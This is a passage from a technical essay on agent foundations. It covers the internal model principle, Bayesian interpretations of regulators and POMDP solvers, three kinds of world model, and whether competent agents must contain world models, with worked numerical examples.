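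Demski and Garrabrant show how this becomes a problem for an agent that knows its own rule. Suppose it must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and it can prove that it will take the five. It can then prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing", because an if-statement with a false first half is true. This makes the five look better. The consistency equation has the same gap, because it allows any posterior after a subjectively impossible input.

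The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent should choose its model. The theorist picks the map from joint states to controller states, but Emmy has to choose among models that are all too small to include the truth. Bayesian updating gives much weaker guarantees in that case, as we saw with the difference counter when its inputs came from a fair coin.

Demski and Garrabrant also discuss *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A person can know the rules of chess and the position on the board and still not know whether White can force a win. Bayes' rule assumes that the reasoner has already worked out all such consequences. This difficulty never comes up for the regulators here, because the observer works out the beliefs and the machine only moves from one state to the next. An agent that had to calculate its own posteriors in limited time would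 face it at every step.

Only the problem of size gets something like an answer, from the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. Because their reasoner is allowed to forget, a small agent can have true but vague beliefs about a larger environment, as the thermostat does.

### Three things a world model can be a model of

In artificial intelligence, a *world model* usually means a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe if it acts in a certain way. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, argue that this covers only one of three cases. An agent and its environment exchange actions and observations, and one can model

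- the environment, by predicting observations from actions;
- the agent, by predicting actions from observations;
- the two together, by predicting the whole exchange as it actually unfolds.

The paper cites embedded agency as the inspiration for the joint model, which includes the agent in what it models. Like the settled system in Theorem II.13, the joint model has no inputs.

For each case they define a smallest possible model. Take two histories of past actions and observations, $h$ and $h'$. The environment model treats them as the same if they give the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions:

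$$\Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h) = \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h').$$

Each group of equivalent histories is a *causal state*, and these are the model's states. The agent model swaps the roles of actions and observations. The joint model compares the probabilities of future exchanges without conditioning on any future input. All three models are unifilar, so the present state and the latest symbols determine the next state.

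An example from the paper shows how much the three can differ. The action "reset" replaces a hidden bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, a sensor reports the bit with a fixed error probability below one half, say 0.1.

A model of the environment by itself needs infinitely many states if it has to be right for every sequence of actions. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the next action is "hold" and the sensor reads 1 again, the odds rise to 81 to 1 and the probability to about 0.988. Another hold with the same reading gives 729 to 1. The odds can grow in this way forever, and each value gives a slightly different probability for the next reading. For example, the chance of reading 1 after another hold is 0.82 when the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9, and about 0.890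 when it is 0.988.

The controller connected to this environment has three memory states, α, β and γ. In α it resets, then always moves to β. In β it holds, then moves to γ if the reading is 1 or back to α if the reading is 0. In γ it holds again, then returns to α. It never holds more than twice in a row, so only five situations can arise.

| Controller state | Probability that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
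|---|---|---|
| α | Irrelevant, since a reset follows | 0.5 |
| β, after reading 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| β, after reading 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| γ, after readings 1 and 1 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| γ, after readings 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint model has these five states, and the agent model has three. We can't get the five from the other two models by multiplying their sizes, since infinity times three is no guide to anything. (Such a product does give an upper limit for finite models, but only if the pair of states is enough to predict the joint future, which needn't be the case.)

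Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues then define an environment model that covers only the actions that can occur in the actual coupling. Given an action that the controller would never take at that point, this *support-restricted* model outputs a failure symbol and stays in a failure state from then on. In the example, it has six states, the five above and the failure state. The paper proves that, in general, the joint model completely determines the restricted one, and every ordinary state of the restricted model corresponds to one or more joint states. The restricted model therefore has at most one more state than the joint model. Restricting the agent model in the same way gives four states in the example, because the noisy sensor can produce any sequence of readings and only the failure state is new.

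Someone looking for a world model inside an AI system that learned from its own behaviour may find a compact representation that describes only the interactions that took place between the system and its environment. That representation could predict the next reading perfectly and still fail to predict what ten holds in a row would show.

### Which of them do a regulator's beliefs resemble?

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues mention the Bayesian reading of the internal model principle only briefly and group it with joint models. This grouping fits Theorems II.13 and IV.5, where the controller models an autonomous whole. Baltieri and colleagues do not discuss the beliefs in Theorem 3.4, so the following comparison is an inference from the definitions.

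Those beliefs are about the environment alone, which rules out the joint model, and they resemble the support-restricted environment model more than the full one. Whether a belief map is consistent depends only on how the environment responds to $r(m)$, the action the agent takes in state $m$. In the thermostat's room, for example, cooling never happens at temperature 1 during the regulating cycle. If cooling at 1 made the temperature jump to 4, the beliefs {1, 2} and {2, 3} would be just as consistent. Subjectively impossible readings also roughly correspond to the failure symbol, because both mark the point beyond which the model specifies nothing.

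But the resemblance is loose, because the thermostat's beliefs also lose information. On its cycle, the thermostat and the room go through four exchanges in a fixed order: heat and read "mid", heat and read "high", cool and read "mid", cool and read "low". The smallest model that predicts this sequence has four states, and the restricted environment model has the same four plus the failure state. The thermostat has only two states. When it is on, its state doesn't determine whether the next reading will be "mid" or "high", though the preceding exchange does. A regulator's beliefs need only be accurate enough to keep it on target, and this can take much less accuracy than predicting the readings.

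If this is right, an agent's success at regulating one thing is poor evidence that it has a world model it could use for planning. Planning means comparing actions, including ones the agent doesn't take, and a regulator's beliefs place no constraint on the actions it doesn't take.

### Adding goals: systems that solve decision problems

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo proposed a stricter reading that does compare actions. It uses the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. A POMDP has hidden states $h$, actions $a$, sensor readings $s$, and probabilities for the next hidden state and reading given the current state and action. Each combination of hidden state and action has a reward $r(h, a)$. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with each step weighted by a factor $\gamma <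 1$ relative to the step before.

The agent can't see the hidden state, so it bases its decisions on a belief $b$ calculated by Bayesian filtering. The value of a belief is the best total that can be expected from it onwards, and it satisfies

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big( \sum_h b(h)\,r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_s P(s \mid b, a)\,V(b_{a,s}) \Big),$$

where $b_{a,s}$ is the belief after action $a$ and reading $s$. The first sum is the expected reward now, and the second is the expected value of the next belief. The optimal action for $b$ is whichever one reaches the maximum.

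Biehl and Virgo apply this to a machine that receives inputs and whose output depends only on its state. An observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map $\psi$. The machine counts as solving that POMDP if its beliefs satisfy the consistency equation, with an assumed model that now also depends on the machine's actions, and if its output in every state $m$ is the optimal action for the belief $\psi(m)$. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

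Their example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. There are two hidden states, two actions and two readings.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from state 1 to state 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of moving from state 2 to state 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of reading 1 if the new state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of reading 1 if the new state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost if the present state is 1 | 4 | 0 |
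| Cost if the present state is 2 | −4 | −3 |

The machine's state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. Under the interpretation, $m$ is the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If $m$ is 0.5, it takes action 2, and the chance that the new hidden state is 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. Suppose the machine then receives reading 2, which has probability 0.1 if the new state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. Multiplying these by 0.45 and 0.55 gives 0.045 and 0.33, so the posterior probability of state 1 is 0.045 / 0.375 = 0.12. The machine's update formula for action 2 and reading 2 simplifies to $(m+4)/(40-5m)$, which gives 4.5 / 37.5, also 0.12.

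This is just above the threshold, so the machine takes action 2 again. After another reading of 2, $m$ falls to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1. If the next reading is also 2, $m$ rises to about 0.638, because under action 1 a reading of 2 is evidence for state 1.

(Biehl and Virgo print the last two rows of the table as rewards, but they fit the policy as costs, which is also how Sondik's title describes his problem. The expected cost of the present step is $8m-4$ for action 1 and $3m-3$ for action 2, so action 1 is cheaper when $m$ is below 0.2. The optimal threshold is lower because it takes later costs into account. If the numbers were rewards, the immediate payoff would favour the opposite choices.)

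The machine never receives the costs as an input. Like the hidden states, they are part of the interpretation, and the machine's actions have to be optimal only in the assumed world.

The observer is therefore also free to choose the goal. If the reward is the same for every action and state, every policy is optimal, and a machine with any consistent interpretation solves that problem. This is the doorstop case again, with an indifferent goal in place of an uninformative belief. Under the stricter definition, though, a machine can fail once an observer has proposed a specific goal. For example, a machine with the same updates as Sondik's that always output action 2 would fail, because action 1 is better when $m$ is below 0.1188.

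The definition also excludes a lot because it requires exact Bayesian updating. If the assumed model describes the thermostat's real room, for instance, the thermostat has to discard information that exact updating would keep. So even though it regulates the room well, it doesn't meet the definition unless the observer invents a different room for it. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision and don't consider them especially realistic.

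### Does good regulation select for a world model?

All these readings start from a full description of a system. People who worry about future AI systems would like to argue in the other direction, from what a system achieves to what it must be like inside. A *selection theorem* does this by showing that if training, evolution or a designer selects systems for a certain behaviour, the selected systems must have a certain structure. The structure of most interest is that of an agent, which *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes as an internal world model together with a search process. The post stresses that being an agent in this sense is a property of a system's structure, not its behaviour, and offers a $5,000 bounty for a precise theorem and proof.

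The internal model principle looks like a candidate for a selection theorem, since it derives the existence of an internal model from successful regulation. A two-part explanation of the principle, whose opening appears on the page *Our Writings*, says it "could be considered a selection theorem". However, the principle does not compare better and worse regulators, so it doesn't show how a model improves as performance does. Its conclusion also holds for a controller that has no effect on the environment it models.

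Alfred Harwood discusses the obstacles in more detail in *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*. He considers the version with detectability, in which the copy is faithful. He thinks its proof is correct, and he prefers its notion of a model to Conant and Ashby's because it covers how the environment changes. But he concludes that the principle is "not very helpful" for the problem of agent-like structure, because its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour, and because a match between states doesn't capture the causal side of a world model. He gives the example of two clocks that agree without being connected.

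His most striking example, which comes from Imran Thobani, is a radioactive rock on a beach. One wave arrives each hour, and high and low waves alternate. If the first wave of the day is high, it throws the rock far up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. Either way, no later wave moves it. The rock's radioactivity decays predictably, so in principle it shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Together with the rock's position, this determines whether the current wave is high or low. For example, if the rock is on the beach and the number of hours is even, the current wave is high. After the first wave, the rock changes without further input, so it meets the conditions of the principle and counts as a model of the waves.

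The belief reading doesn't remove this problem, and in one respect makes it worse. In the restatement by Baltieri and colleagues, the rock models the whole system of rock and waves but not the waves alone, because each kind of wave goes with two different states of the rock, which violates the uniqueness assumption. But an observer can still attribute to the rock a belief about the waves. "Beach, even hour" stands for certainty that the wave is high, "beach, odd hour" for certainty that it is low, and the two seabed states for the reverse. These beliefs are consistent, true and as specific as possible. The rock even acquired them from evidence, since its position records the first wave.

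Theorem 3.4 does repair some of the seven defects, as the table shows.

| What Harwood finds missing | What Theorem 3.4 provides |
|---|---|
| A controller that keeps using its sensors while on target | Provided |
| A causal link from the world to the model | Allowed, but not required |
| Conditions strict enough to exclude the rock | Not provided; the conditions are weaker |
| A model of bad states as well as good ones | Not provided; the beliefs cover only the regulating set |
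| Optimization, meaning movement from bad states to good ones | Not provided; the system may start on target and never have to recover |
| Randomness | Partly; the authors expect an extension to several possible next states |
| Explicit actions by the controller | Provided, though the actions need not make any difference |

The repairs defeat the purpose of a selection theorem, which is to rule out some internal structures. By Theorem 3.4, a system is a good regulator if and only if it has a certain interpretation, so the theorem excludes no internal structure for regulators in general, and Harwood's verdict still holds.

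For a particular task, the belief reading can show that a good regulator must have informative beliefs. In the thermostat's room, the good temperatures are 1 to 3, and each step of heating or cooling changes the temperature by 1. When a good regulator is in a state that heats, its belief can't include 3, because the room would warm to 4. When it is in a state that cools, its belief can't include 1. Every state therefore rules out at least one good temperature, so no good regulator of this room has uninformative beliefs, whatever its mechanism. It also needs at least two states, because a regulator with one state would always heat or always cool, and three such steps in a row leave the good range. Virgo and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows directly from their definitions. It is a very small selection theorem, in which the task determines how much a regulator's state must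 reveal about the room. It doesn't cover whether there is a search process or how the regulator uses its state.

### A world model recovered from competence at many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt draw much stronger conclusions from behaviour by assuming much more about it. Their theorem covers an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and fixed probabilities for moving between them. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must have at least two actions.

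The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and alternatives between such sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. For $n$ above 1, they prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

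$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

We get the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a hatch, and the true probability is 0.3. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the hatch opens at most $k$ times in ten presses, or it opens more than $k$ times. The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. For $k = 2$, the first alternative succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so a competent agent takes the second. For $k = 3$, the first succeeds with probability 0.65, so the agent switches. From the switch at 3 out of 10, we infer that the probability is around 0.3. An agent with $\delta$ below 0.38 must make both choices, because the wrong one at $k = 2$ would give it only 62 per cent of the best possible chance of success.

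Deeper goals give more accurate estimates. For $P = 0.3$ and a perfect agent, the error bound is about 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.0065 at depth 10,001. With $\delta = 0.2$, the bound at depth 101 rises only to about 0.072. No comparable bound holds at depth 1. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its actions need not have learned the transition probabilities.

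This differs from Theorem 3.4 in its assumptions and in the model it recovers. A regulator has one goal, and an observer who sees it succeed can attribute many beliefs to it, most of them vague. The agent in the newer theorem is competent at a huge range of goals that the observer already knows, which leaves hardly any freedom in the choice of model. The recovered model also has to be close to the real environment, whereas an assumed model may be pure invention. In the terms of Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, the recovered model describes the environment without restricting it to one pattern of behaviour, because the goals make the agent try every action in every state. For example, a thermostat's model can leave out what cooling at temperature 1 would do, but the model of an agent that must be ready for any goal has to include it.

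The theorem still places the model in the agent's choices, not in any particular mechanism. A giant table of correct responses to every goal would count as having a model, since the observer could extract the same probabilities from it. The objection that the observer supplies the model is weaker here than it was for the machine that only records its inputs, because one short procedure extracts the model from every agent that meets the assumptions.

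Its agent is much closer to Alexei than to Emmy, though. It sees the full state of an environment that doesn't include the agent's own memory or reasoning, and it is competent at every goal up to the given depth. An agent inside its world would have to store the ability to meet all those goals in some part of that world, and would see only what its sensors detect.
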